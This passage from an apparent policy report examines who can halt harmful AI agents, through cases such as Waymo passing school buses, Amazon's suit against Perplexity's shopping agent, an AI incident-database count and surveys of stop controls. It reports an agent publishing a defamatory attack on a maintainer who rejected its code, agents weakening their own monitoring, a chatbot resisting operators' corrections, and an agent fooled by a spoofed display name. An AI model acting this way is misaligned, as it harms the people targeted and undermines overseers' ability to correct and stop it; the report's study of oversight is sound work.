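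| *Agents of Chaos* | The agent's owner | A researcher using the owner's name | The agent accepted a display name as proof of identity |

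## What people harmed by someone else's agent can do to stop it

The umbrella maker has no login on the retailer's systems and no contract with the developer, so it cannot stop the purchasing agent itself. It can ask the retailer to halt the agent, complain to a public authority, refuse the orders or sue. Outsiders have tried versions of all four against real agents. In the cases below, the only outsider that made an unwilling company stop was a regulator with the power to suspend the company's permits.

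### Asking the company

Driverless taxis have the longest record of outsiders asking for a halt, because they share the streets with fire engines, police cars and school buses. Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, develops its own driving software and controls its cars, so there is little doubt about who can halt them.

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. From August 2025, cameras on Austin's school buses recorded Waymo cars driving past. On 20 November, the school district asked Waymo to immediately stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. By then it had counted 19 violations, about 1.5 a week, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025).

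Waymo had updated its software three days before the letter and believed its cars now handled stopped buses better than human drivers do. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district was unconvinced because five of the violations had come in November, after Waymo said it had made changes to fix the problem. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, told WSMV (*Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025) that the company disagreed with the district's risk assessment and "respectfully declined to stop operating".

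The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, had opened an investigation on 17 October, after a Waymo car failed to stop properly for a bus in Georgia. On 10 December Waymo told NHTSA that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles. Under American car safety law a recall can be a software update, as this one was, so it took no cars off the road. The violations continued, and the district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district repeated its request and told Education Week (2026) that it was exploring "any and all legal recourse".

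A second federal body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), then began its own investigation. It lists the school district as a party alongside Waymo, which gives the district a formal role in finding out what went wrong. But the NTSB can only make recommendations. NHTSA had responded with an investigation and a recall, neither of which kept the cars away from the buses. The district couldn't impose that restriction itself because Texas law leaves the regulation of driverless cars to the state.

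The district was worried about one situation that Waymo's cars kept getting wrong. It had video, a police force and a running count, far more than most affected parties could bring, but the decision still belonged to the company whose cars were at fault. Waymo may have been right that its cars made Austin's streets safer overall. *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars* includes a statement to FOX 7 Austin from its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, that the cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. But that is the company's own figure, and it covers driving in general rather than the situation that worried the district.

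### When nobody knows whose agent it is

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun because it came from an AI agent, and the project requires a person to be involved in new contributions. The agent responded by publishing a 1,100-word attack on his character.

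Shambaugh had nobody to ask to halt the agent, because its account didn't say who ran it. He reconstructed its activity from public records in his series of blog posts about the case, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the attack about eight hours in, and then continued offering code to other projects. It ran on OpenClaw, so Shambaugh appealed to everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether it was theirs.

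The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, apologised and called the project a "social experiment". According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator claimed not to have ordered the post or read it before it went up. The agent kept running for six days after publishing the post, and the operator never explained why. The operator was following the agent's work during those days and, when it mentioned the negative feedback, reportedly told it to "act more professional".

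No model developer was well placed to stop the agent. The operator switched between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything the agent did. If one company had cut off the account, the agent could presumably have continued with another company's model. GitHub, which hosted the agent's code and blog, could have suspended it there but could not have shut down the program, which was running on the operator's own virtual machine.

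Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account visible as a public record. The account has since gone quiet, probably because the operator switched the agent off. The attack had already persuaded some readers, and Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. He wants rules that would make agents traceable to the people who run them and require platforms to enforce this. Such rules would at least have told him whom to contact, although the Austin school district knew whom to contact and still failed.

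### Regulators and emergency officials

San Francisco had a similar dispute in 2023, but it ended differently. The fire department complained for months that robotaxis were driving into emergency scenes and blocking its engines. The city could not restrict them because California law also reserves that power for the state. In August, a state commission allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise to expand despite the city's objections.

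On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then began to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, with immediate effect. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless cars in every other state. It never reopened the service, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024.

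The DMV could act without a court order or Cruise's agreement, because Cruise needed the permits to operate. It still took 22 days, partly because Cruise held the best evidence. The DMV said the company had not shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted in a federal criminal case that it had submitted a false report about the crash. A regulator that relies on a company's records may learn that an agent is dangerous later than the people the agent has hurt.

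Under California rules that took effect on 1 July 2026, a local emergency official can send a robotaxi company a geofencing message marking an area its cars must leave or avoid, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to comply. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* adds that companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. A company whose cars ignore the restriction risks losing its permit or having it restricted, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

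A fire captain can use this power without having to show that the cars are faulty or persuade the company. The order is easy to justify because it covers a limited area and the cars can keep carrying passengers elsewhere. The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, so a car stuck behind a fire engine might take longer to leave, which is presumably why crews also need the override.

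The Austin school district probably could not have used such a power even in California, since daily school transport is not an emergency. Another California rule fits its problem better. It lets police who see a driverless car break a traffic law send the company a formal notice of noncompliance. The notice doesn't halt the car, but a series of them would give the DMV evidence from a source other than the company.

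The EU's AI Act gives affected people two rights, neither of which can halt a system by itself. Under Article 85, anyone with reason to think someone has broken the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article sets no deadline for deciding and doesn't require the authority to suspend the system in the meantime. If the screening agent described earlier rejects a job applicant because of a gap in her work history, she can report it but may wait a long time to learn what happened. The umbrella maker would have less to report, because the purchasing agent probably breaks no rule in the Act.

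Article 86 would let the applicant ask the employer for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based on the output of certain high-risk systems, so like Articles 82 and 83 it is probably of little use before December 2027. The explanation comes after the rejection, but it could still help halt the agent, because an applicant who learns that the agent rejects everyone with a gap has much better evidence for a complaint or a lawsuit.

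### Shutting the agent out

Affected parties can also keep an agent away from their own property, as Hugging Face did when it removed OpenAI's agents from its systems. They don't need anyone's permission to do this, but it protects only them. After Shambaugh kept an agent's code out of matplotlib, the agent went on to other projects.

Blocking works only if the affected party can tell the agent apart from other users. Amazon has had trouble doing this with Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet's built-in agent, the Assistant, can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise this. Amazon wanted the Assistant to identify itself with a user-agent string, a label that a browser sends to each website it visits. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use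 the label, which would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it.

Amazon tried to block Perplexity's Assistant by technical means and demanded in writing that Perplexity stop, but MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports that neither kept the Assistant out. The Assistant works through the customer's own computer and account, so its visits can look to Amazon much like the customer's. If Amazon mistakes a customer for the Assistant, it turns away someone who wanted to buy something.

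According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon also blocked Meta's agent Muse in September 2026. Amazon is large enough to keep detecting and blocking new agents, but a volunteer maintainer or a small umbrella factory would depend much more on agents identifying themselves honestly.

Some people tried a cruder way of stopping the agent that attacked Shambaugh. Commenters on his blog wrote that many people had posted a string of text on the agent's pages because it makes Anthropic's Claude models refuse to continue. The agent might stop if it read the string while running on Claude, but its operator could avoid this by switching to another company's model. The string may also have stopped chatbots it wasn't meant for. Shambaugh found that chatbots often broke off when he asked them to research the case, and these commenters thought the string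 was the likely reason.

### Going to court

A court can order a company to stop an agent, and a company that disobeys risks a penalty for contempt of court. Such an order is an injunction. Because a trial can take years, American courts may grant a preliminary injunction at the start of a case. The person asking for it generally has to show four things:

- they will probably win the case
- they will probably suffer harm in the meantime that money could not repair
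- the order would be fair, given what each side stands to lose
- the order would serve the public interest

The umbrella maker would probably fail on the second, since the retailer can pay for wasted cloth. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days or hours, but the test is much the same, and in federal courts the order normally lasts no more than 14 days. The judge may also require security, money to cover the other side's losses if the restraining order turns out to be a mistake. The security and lawyers' fees together could easily cost a small supplier more than the orders it wants to stop.

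Amazon could afford all of this and sued Perplexity in November 2025. It relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and argued that Perplexity was entering its computers without permission.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Amazon sues |
| 9 March 2026 | A district judge orders Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts |
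| 17 March | An appeals court has put the order on hold by the day it was due to take effect |
| 4 August | The appeals court cancels the order and returns the case to the district court |
| 18 August | Amazon asks the full appeals court to reconsider |
| 10 September | The court refuses |
| By 21 September | Amazon files an amended complaint and accuses Perplexity of having misled the appeals court |

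After more than ten months of litigation, the courts had not kept the Assistant off Amazon for a single day. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the appeals court paused the March order before it took effect.

The appeals court treated the Assistant as the customer's tool. The Assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the customer's computer to carry out on Amazon's site. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, because Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, the judges concluded that the customer was the one accessing Amazon.

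The court noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service. But each customer controls only their own use of the Assistant, whereas Perplexity could withdraw it from Amazon for everybody at once. Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon might now sue the users themselves. He worries that people could break the law by visiting a website without first checking whether it allows their software.

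The ruling covers only the federal hacking law and a similar California one, and leaves Amazon free to bring other claims, such as breach of contract. A court could also rule differently on an agent that runs on its developer's own servers and contacts websites from there, as many now do. In a brief that MLex summarises (2026), the Software & Information Industry Association objected that the decision leaves unclear when the company behind an agent is responsible for what the agent does.

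Shambaugh would have faced other obstacles. An injunction has to bind somebody, and the agent's operator stayed anonymous even after coming forward. He could have sued an unnamed defendant and asked the court to make GitHub disclose what it knew about the account, but that takes weeks at best. American courts are also very reluctant to forbid speech before a trial has found it false. Even an order to remove the blog post would not have stopped the agent from writing another.

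The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US federal law passed in 2025, lets people whose intimate images are published without consent ask the platform to remove them, without going to court. The law also covers fake images made with AI. Since May 2026, the platform has had to remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies it knows about. The victim doesn't have to find out who made the image or whether an agent posted it. But the law only requires the platform to remove images, so an agent could make a slightly different one and the victim would have to send another request. The law would not have helped Shambaugh, because the attack on him was text.

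### The case against giving outsiders more power

An easy way to stop an agent is also easy to abuse. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco discovered that a robotaxi would not move with a traffic cone on its bonnet, and they encouraged others to try it. Anyone with a cone could stop a car in the middle of a street, even with a passenger inside. Most of the people who did this were protesting against robotaxis in general and had not seen that particular car do anything wrong. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is open to similar, less visible abuse. It provides no procedure for the person who posted an image to contest its removal, and it protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, so platforms have good reason to grant dubious requests.

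California's geofencing rule addresses much of this objection by giving the power to officials whose identity a company can check. Checking the identity of ordinary people would be harder, but a business often knows who its suppliers are. The retailer could let the umbrella maker pause umbrella orders through its existing supplier account, so that a malicious supplier could hold up only its own product.

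Competitors are a harder problem, because they may have both a real complaint and a reason to exaggerate it. Amazon says it is defending website owners' right to decide which AI agents may enter their secure systems. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined Mozilla and others in supporting Perplexity. Its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) argues that letting website owners decide which tools people use to reach their sites would harm competition.

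The appeals court dealt with this by looking at the harm. Amazon's main evidence was that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product for a customer. The judges found this weak and abstract, and Amazon's security concerns did not convince them. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes them as writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Asking for proof of harm is a reasonable way to separate a real complaint from a commercial one, but it is slow, and a company with a faulty agent can keep it running during the months of argument. Goldman accepts that websites need to be able to keep out hostile visitors, but he expects them to claim more of that power than they need, and he sees no easy answer.

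A halt can also hurt people who had no part in the dispute. The Austin district's request would have taken Waymo's cars out of service for more than eight hours of every school day. Some passengers would have lost their ride to work, and some of them would have switched to human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses. As a compromise, Waymo could have kept its cars off streets with school bus stops during those hours. California's rule already requires companies to be able to clear an area within minutes, so a robotaxi company could probably avoid a known list of streets.

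Affected parties might gain more from a guaranteed answer than from a stop button of their own. On the European trains described earlier, a passenger's alarm stops the train only if the driver fails to respond. The retailer could treat a supplier's warning the same way and hold the orders in question unless a named buyer confirms them within an hour. The buyer could then resolve a false alarm with a phone call, and the umbrella maker would no longer depend on the agent to read its email.

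## What counts of AI incidents and surveys of organisations show

Individual cases can't show how often people stop harmful AI systems, or who usually does it. Perez tried to find out by counting cases in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI, which the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. Several surveys have also asked organisations whether, and how quickly, they could stop their own AI systems.

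### Two language models as coders

The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026, going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then coded the other 1,400 separately, each reading a summary and up to eight reports per incident. They first decided whether the AI system was central to the harm, and this step removed 187 incidents, leaving 1,213. The models also recorded what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been possible.

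Perez fixed these questions before the coding began. He also posted his rules for settling disagreements in a public registry before applying them to the whole set of incidents, although he had already looked at the disagreements in 200 of them.

The models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Some of that agreement is chance, because two coders who usually answer "no stop" will often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, giving 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility. Kappa can understate agreement when most answers fall into one category, as they did here. But in the last trial of the rules it had reached 0.77 for what stopped the system, so the rules worked less well on the full database than the trial suggested.

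The models can also be wrong when they agree. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which they agreed, chosen mainly for their difficulty or seriousness, and changed the answer in five.

### Who stopped the systems

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80%. The other 241 divide as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A decision by a private institution, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
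| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by an infrastructure provider, such as a platform or cloud firm | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off built into the system | 32 | 13% |

Agencies and courts made 99 of the stops, about two in five. Few AI laws contain a binding stop requirement, so the agencies and courts probably relied mostly on older powers. California, for example, suspended the driverless-testing permit of the car company Pony.ai in 2021, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022. Some of the court orders presumably began with a complaint from an affected party, but the count doesn't record who first asked for each stop.

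Built-in cut-offs come last, but the database may undercount them. It depends on reports, and a cut-off that acts before anyone is hurt may never produce a news report.

The same problem affects the 80% figure. If the night clerk had stopped the purchasing agent after the second umbrella order, nobody would have written about it. The database includes near harms but doesn't label them consistently, so Perez couldn't measure their share. It is also skewed towards recent and highly visible harms, such as deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI). The 80% therefore describes publicly reported failures, not the chance that a harmful AI system will keep running.

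The count also depends on how a stop is defined. Perez doesn't count a withdrawal that comes after the harm is complete. He recorded no stop in the 2016 case of a Californian shopping mall that took its security robots off patrol within days of one running into a small child. But he did record one in 2018, when Uber suspended its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. That harm was also complete, so it is hard to see why he treated the two cases differently.

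Disagreements between the coders change the 80% much less. Perez resolved most unsettled cases in favour of a stop, and resolving them the other way would raise the figure to about 86%. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, the figure was 83%.

### Unused stops and missing stops

Perez found no incident in which stopping the system was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 unstopped cases, somebody had a switch or a legal power that could have stopped the system, but nobody used it. The umbrella orders would fall into this group, because the clerk had a button and permission to press it.

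In the other 632 cases, a means of stopping the system was possible but missing. In 506 of them, the technology existed but nobody had the legal authority to use it or to make somebody else use it. In the remaining 126, the technology itself was missing. One of these was a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras didn't distinguish from a bright sky. No technology then available could have recognised the danger and stopped the car in time.

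It is often hard to tell an unused stop from a missing one. If a company could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to, one coder might say that a stop was available, and another that nobody had the authority to require it. The models split in this way on 273 of the 972 cases. Perez treated the stop in these cases as available but unused unless another rule applied. The models had agreed on 469 of the 632 missing stops, so at most 163 of the disputed cases ended up in that group, and at least 110 of the 340 unused stops were disputed.

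Perez's main example of missing legal authority is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. American courts continued to use it in bail and sentencing decisions despite evidence of inaccuracy and racial bias, and he argues that no institution existed to review or suspend it. But the Wisconsin Supreme Court did review its use in sentencing and allowed it with some cautions, which looks at least partly like a court declining to use a power it had.

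The figure of 506 also depends heavily on one rule. Perez told the coders to treat deepfakes and similar AI-made content spread through platforms as cases of missing legal authority. He reasoned that these cases mainly lacked a duty to remove the content and a way to enforce that duty across borders. The rule is defensible, but he also notes in the coding rules that platforms can't reliably screen such content in advance, which is a technical problem.

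Perez tested part of the rule's effect. The rule had settled 78 disagreements between the models, and reversing all of them would lower the legal share of missing stops from 80% to 77% or 68%, depending on how those cases were reclassified. But the models had also applied the rule in cases where they agreed, and both cited it in 249 of the 506. Leaving those 249 out would make the legal share 67%. Counting them as technical would make it 41%, and legal authority would no longer be the usual missing part. Some of the 249 might have been classed as legal gaps without the rule, so 41% is an extreme case, but it shows how much one decision about deepfakes can affect the result.

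### How incidents with AI agents differ

Only 120 of the 1,213 incidents involved what Perez calls agentic systems. His definition is close to this report's definition of an AI agent and includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots. The table compares agentic systems with assistive systems, which support a human decision, and with all other systems.

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
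|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assistive | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |
| All | 1,213 | 241 | 340 | 506 | 126 |

Perez gives the share of each type that somebody stopped, and his paper and its supplement give the same numbers for missing authority and technology. He doesn't publish the unused stops by type, so those figures come from subtracting the other columns from each row's total. They add up to his overall 340.

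People or institutions stopped 32% of the agentic incidents, compared with 18% of the non-agentic ones. The difference remained when Perez controlled for the type of harm. He couldn't tell whether institutions are more wary of autonomous machines or the machines are more dangerous. The difference may also arise because many of these systems are driverless cars, whose makers often need a permit that an agency can suspend.

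Of the 82 agentic incidents that nobody stopped, 47 (57%) had a stop available that nobody used. The other 35 lacked a stop, and in 30 of those (37% of the 82) the missing part was the technology. Perez concludes that for agentic systems the missing element is usually the technical capacity to stop, which is true of the 35 but not of all 82. A law that only required companies to build stop controls would therefore not address the 47 incidents where a stop was already available.

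The 57% is also well above the share for the whole set, where 35% of unstopped cases had an unused stop. The deepfake rule exaggerates this contrast because it classifies many non-agentic cases as missing legal authority. Without the 249 cases in which both models cited the rule, the share for the whole set would be 47%. Assistive systems had the highest share of unused stops, at 64%, perhaps because a person was already making the decision and could have ignored the system's advice.

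Forty-seven cases is a small sample, and Perez considers the degree of autonomy one of his least reliable classifications, although he reviewed the disputed cases himself. Moving seven of the 47 to the group with no stop would eliminate the majority, and moving about 18 would lower the share to the 35% for the whole set. The published categories also don't separate a person who saw the danger and hesitated from one who never noticed it. Earlier evidence on stop-work rules and on people who monitor machines suggests that both happen, and they need different remedies.

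Most of the 30 incidents with missing technology have little in common with the purchasing agent. Fifteen involved vehicles, eight involved robots, six involved software agents and one involved another kind of system. A car that fails to recognise a lorry needs better sensors or software, and no stop button would help in the second before a crash, whereas a software agent usually acts through accounts that somebody can close. Six incidents are too few to show how often companies lack the means to stop software agents.

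The database has even less evidence about systems that resist a stop, with Perez finding two cases. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting an unrelated political topic into its answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. His copy of the database predates OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and the October cases in which agents weakened their own monitoring.

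### Whether organisations could stop their own AI

Surveys can reach organisations where nothing has gone wrong, whereas incident databases contain failures. The largest survey on stopping AI systems is the 2026 AI Pulse Poll by ISACA, a professional association for people in IT audit, security and related fields. ISACA (2026) asked more than 3,400 people in these fields around the world how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident. Of the respondents, 56% didn't know, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer.

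ISACA (2026) reports that 59% of its poll's 681 European respondents didn't know how long halting an AI system would take, and 21% said they could do it within half an hour. It suggests that in most organisations a faulty system could therefore run unchecked for more than half an hour. The answers don't support that, because some of the 59% may work for organisations that could stop a system in minutes. An auditor, for example, may not know how long a halt would take even if a colleague in the IT department does.

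In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39% of respondents didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding its AI systems, which is a problem if one of them is on duty when a system needs to be halted. According to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12% said their organisation had such a process and tested it regularly. Most of the 32% who expected to halt a system within an hour were therefore probably estimating rather than remembering a drill.

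The poll is limited evidence about AI agents because its question covered AI systems in general, which could include a chatbot that takes no actions. The question was also about a security incident, which is a relatively clear reason to stop a system. In the umbrella case, nobody has attacked the retailer, and its security team might not consider a run of strange orders its responsibility. Stopping an agent for an ordinary fault could take longer, because someone first has to decide who should deal with it.

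Respondents were also unsure about responsibility. When ISACA asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the head of information or technology and 13% the head of information security, while 20% didn't know. Someone responsible for harm doesn't necessarily have the right or the means to halt a system. The retailer's head of purchasing, for example, couldn't do so from a restaurant. ISACA sells training and certificates in AI auditing and security, so it benefits from a finding that organisations are unprepared, though less directly than a company selling stop controls would.

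### Surveys by companies with something to sell

Several vendors have published more alarming figures, and some of these are exaggerated when others repeat them. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* describes a survey of 230 US banking professionals by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks. The survey asked in which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared. Of the respondents, 34% chose kill-switch procedures and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. The headline's 72% is the sum of these two figures, and "lack" misstates the answers, because a bank could have a working kill switch and still consider it the weakest part of its preparations.

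Kiteworks, which sells data security software, reports in *Your AI Agent Will Eventually Misbehave. Can You Stop It?* that 60% of organisations "cannot terminate a misbehaving agent". The news site Forkast gives the same percentage for organisations that cannot terminate one quickly, which would also include an organisation that can stop an agent but needs two hours to do it. Wondrasek (2026), in *The 35% Problem*, puts Kiteworks' sample at 225 security leaders.

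Wondrasek's title refers to another survey, by Writer, a company that sells AI agents. The survey reportedly found that 35% of organisations couldn't shut down a rogue agent after deploying it. Wondrasek acknowledges that the method is unverified but treats the Kiteworks figure as corroboration. The gap between 35% and 60% suggests instead that the answer depends heavily on the question and who is asked.

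The security company Salt Security found that 17.5% of organisations could interrupt agents automatically and 12.5% fully tracked what their agents did, according to Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says*. The first figure leaves out organisations that rely on a person to stop an agent, so the retailer would not be counted even on a night when the clerk was ready to press the button. The tracking figure may matter more, since an organisation that can't see what an agent is doing is unlikely to stop it in time. Nearly half of the respondents reported or suspected that agents had acted without authorisation.

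Deloitte, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, found that about 80% of the organisations it surveyed lacked mature governance for agents. Its examples of mature governance are clear limits on what agents may decide, real-time monitoring and audit trails. These would help someone decide when to halt an agent, but an organisation with none of them might still be able to switch it off.

Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* describes a survey in which 30% of AI agent trials had ended or paused indefinitely. Many organisations hadn't cleaned up after these trials, although the agents had received login credentials and access to live systems. Someone who restarted such an agent or stole its credentials could use that access. The survey also found that 47% of respondents had no reliable list of their agents, which would make it hard to find the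 ones that still needed shutting down.

All these surveys rely on what people believe or are willing to admit about their organisations. A better measure would be to stop a running agent without warning and record the time until its last action ends.

### Stop controls in thirty agent products

An organisation's ability to stop an agent depends partly on the product it bought. The latest edition of the AI Agent Index covers 30 prominent products: 12 chat assistants, five agents that operate a web browser or device, and 13 business platforms. Its researchers found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them, but none for four autonomous agents. The published summary doesn't place the remaining six in either group, so they can't be counted as lacking a stop control.

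For four products, Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop the agent. They also list six business platforms whose agents can start in response to an event, such as an incoming email, and then work without human involvement. Two products, IBM watsonx and n8n, are in both groups. Another of the four, HubSpot Breeze, asks for approval of actions by default, but customers can set its agents to run in the background without approval.

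A user may also be able to stop an agent but not correct it. Staufer and colleagues found that users can't easily intervene or steer Perplexity's Comet or the Browser Use agent while it is working on a task. A user who notices a small mistake halfway through may have to choose between abandoning the task and letting the mistake stand, and may decide to let the agent finish.

Users also need to see what an agent is doing to decide whether to stop it. Ten of the 30 products show detailed records of the agent's actions and reasoning, and six show only a summary of its reasoning. For many of the business platforms, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether a customer can monitor individual runs.

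The index describes products as they were at the end of 2025, and some have probably gained stop controls since. Before publication, the researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, for example by pointing out a missed control. Only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments.

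## How proposed ways of assigning halt authority hold up against the evidence

In 340 of the incidents Perez counted, somebody could have stopped a harmful AI system but nobody did. One likely reason is that whoever stops a system has to deal with the disruption, while other people may suffer most of the harm if it keeps running.

### Why it matters who decides

Suppose a company's agent starts behaving oddly. Halting it would cost the company $50,000 in lost business. If the agent is faulty and keeps running, the company will lose $100,000, and outsiders such as suppliers will lose $1,000,000. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that a halt would prevent all the harm.

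A company that counts only its own losses halts the agent when the chance of harm exceeds 50% ($50,000 divided by $100,000). If it counted everyone's losses, it would halt the agent above about 4.5% ($50,000 divided by $1,100,000). Between those two thresholds, the company keeps the agent running, although halting it would be better overall. At a 20% chance, for example, the expected harm is $220,000, but the company expects to bear only $20,000 of it.

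The employee watching the agent may want even more certainty before halting it. Suppose she treats the company's losses as her own, but also fears blame for a needless halt as much as losing another $50,000. If p is the chance of harm, her expected loss is $50,000 + $50,000 × (1 − p) if she halts the agent now and $100,000 × p if she waits. The two are equal when p is two-thirds, so the fear of blame raises her threshold for halting from 50% to about 67%. Protecting her from reprisal would bring it back to 50%, but no lower, because she would still be counting only the company's losses.

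Making the company pay for outsiders' losses would lower its threshold to 4.5%. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for legal changes that would make AI companies liable for what their systems do. If the company expected to pay only a tenth of outsiders' losses, because few of them would sue, its threshold would fall only to 25%. Liability can't make a company pay more than it owns.

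In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND as saying that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch". Vermeer thinks this is true even where the switch is trivial to build, because shutting a system down has competitive and operational costs.

Six proposals would put the decision in different hands.

| Who decides | Who is likely to see the danger | Who can carry out the halt | Who pays for a mistaken halt | Who restarts the agent |
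|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | The person at the control | The same person | The deployer and its customers | A named member of staff |
| A named person, whom anyone may ask | The person asking | The named person, if they have the right access | Mostly the deployer | The named person, preferably after a review |
| The developer's automatic system | The developer's monitor, if the fault shows in the model's activity | The developer | The developer's customers | The developer's staff |
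| A government agency | Usually someone outside the agency | The developer | The developer and everyone who relies on its model | The agency or the developer, depending on the law |
| Each party that controls a part | Any of them | Each party, for its own part | Other users of that part | Whoever the order or agreement names |
| Whoever renews the agent's permission | Possibly nobody | The chip, server or account that needs the permission | Everyone who depends on it | Whoever renews the permission |

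### Let anyone press stop

An agent that controls a machine can hurt someone standing next to it. Perez would require the maker of such equipment to fit a clearly marked manual control that works independently of the agent. Anyone present could use it to begin a safe stop without a password or technical knowledge. He accepts that this helps only with dangers that someone on the spot can interrupt.

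The escalator incidents partly support his proposal. When the woman's clothing caught in July 2026, a rider next to her quickly stopped the escalator, but the riders at the same station in February did not press the button. Permission to stop a machine is not enough if people don't recognise the danger, or if they expect someone else to act. The machine also needs a safe state to stop in. Stopping a kitchen robot is usually safe, but it may not be if the robot is holding a pan of hot oil.

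People may also stop a machine for fun or in protest. According to Perez, using a railway emergency control without reasonable cause is an offence that carries a fine. A fine deters pranksters, but like the employee's fear of blame, it could also make honest people hesitate. The condition "without reasonable cause" reduces this problem, because a passenger who had good reason to worry but was wrong has not committed the offence.

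Stop commands are easier to misuse with software agents because the sender doesn't have to be physically present. A stranger has already shut down an agent by copying its owner's display name. Perez warns that a system that obeys any plausible request "can be commandeered as easily as halted". He would require proof of the sender's identity and their right to stop the agent. The checks would run outside the agent, so that it could not decide whether the command was valid or disable the mechanism that carries it out.

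Supporters of a universal stop could reply that a short, reversible pause needs less proof than a shutdown. The retailer could let every employee with a company login hold the umbrella orders until morning, but let only the head of purchasing cancel them or change the agent's settings. Most people who might notice a strange order could then act, and a malicious employee could at worst delay the orders.

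### Let anyone ask, and give someone a duty to decide

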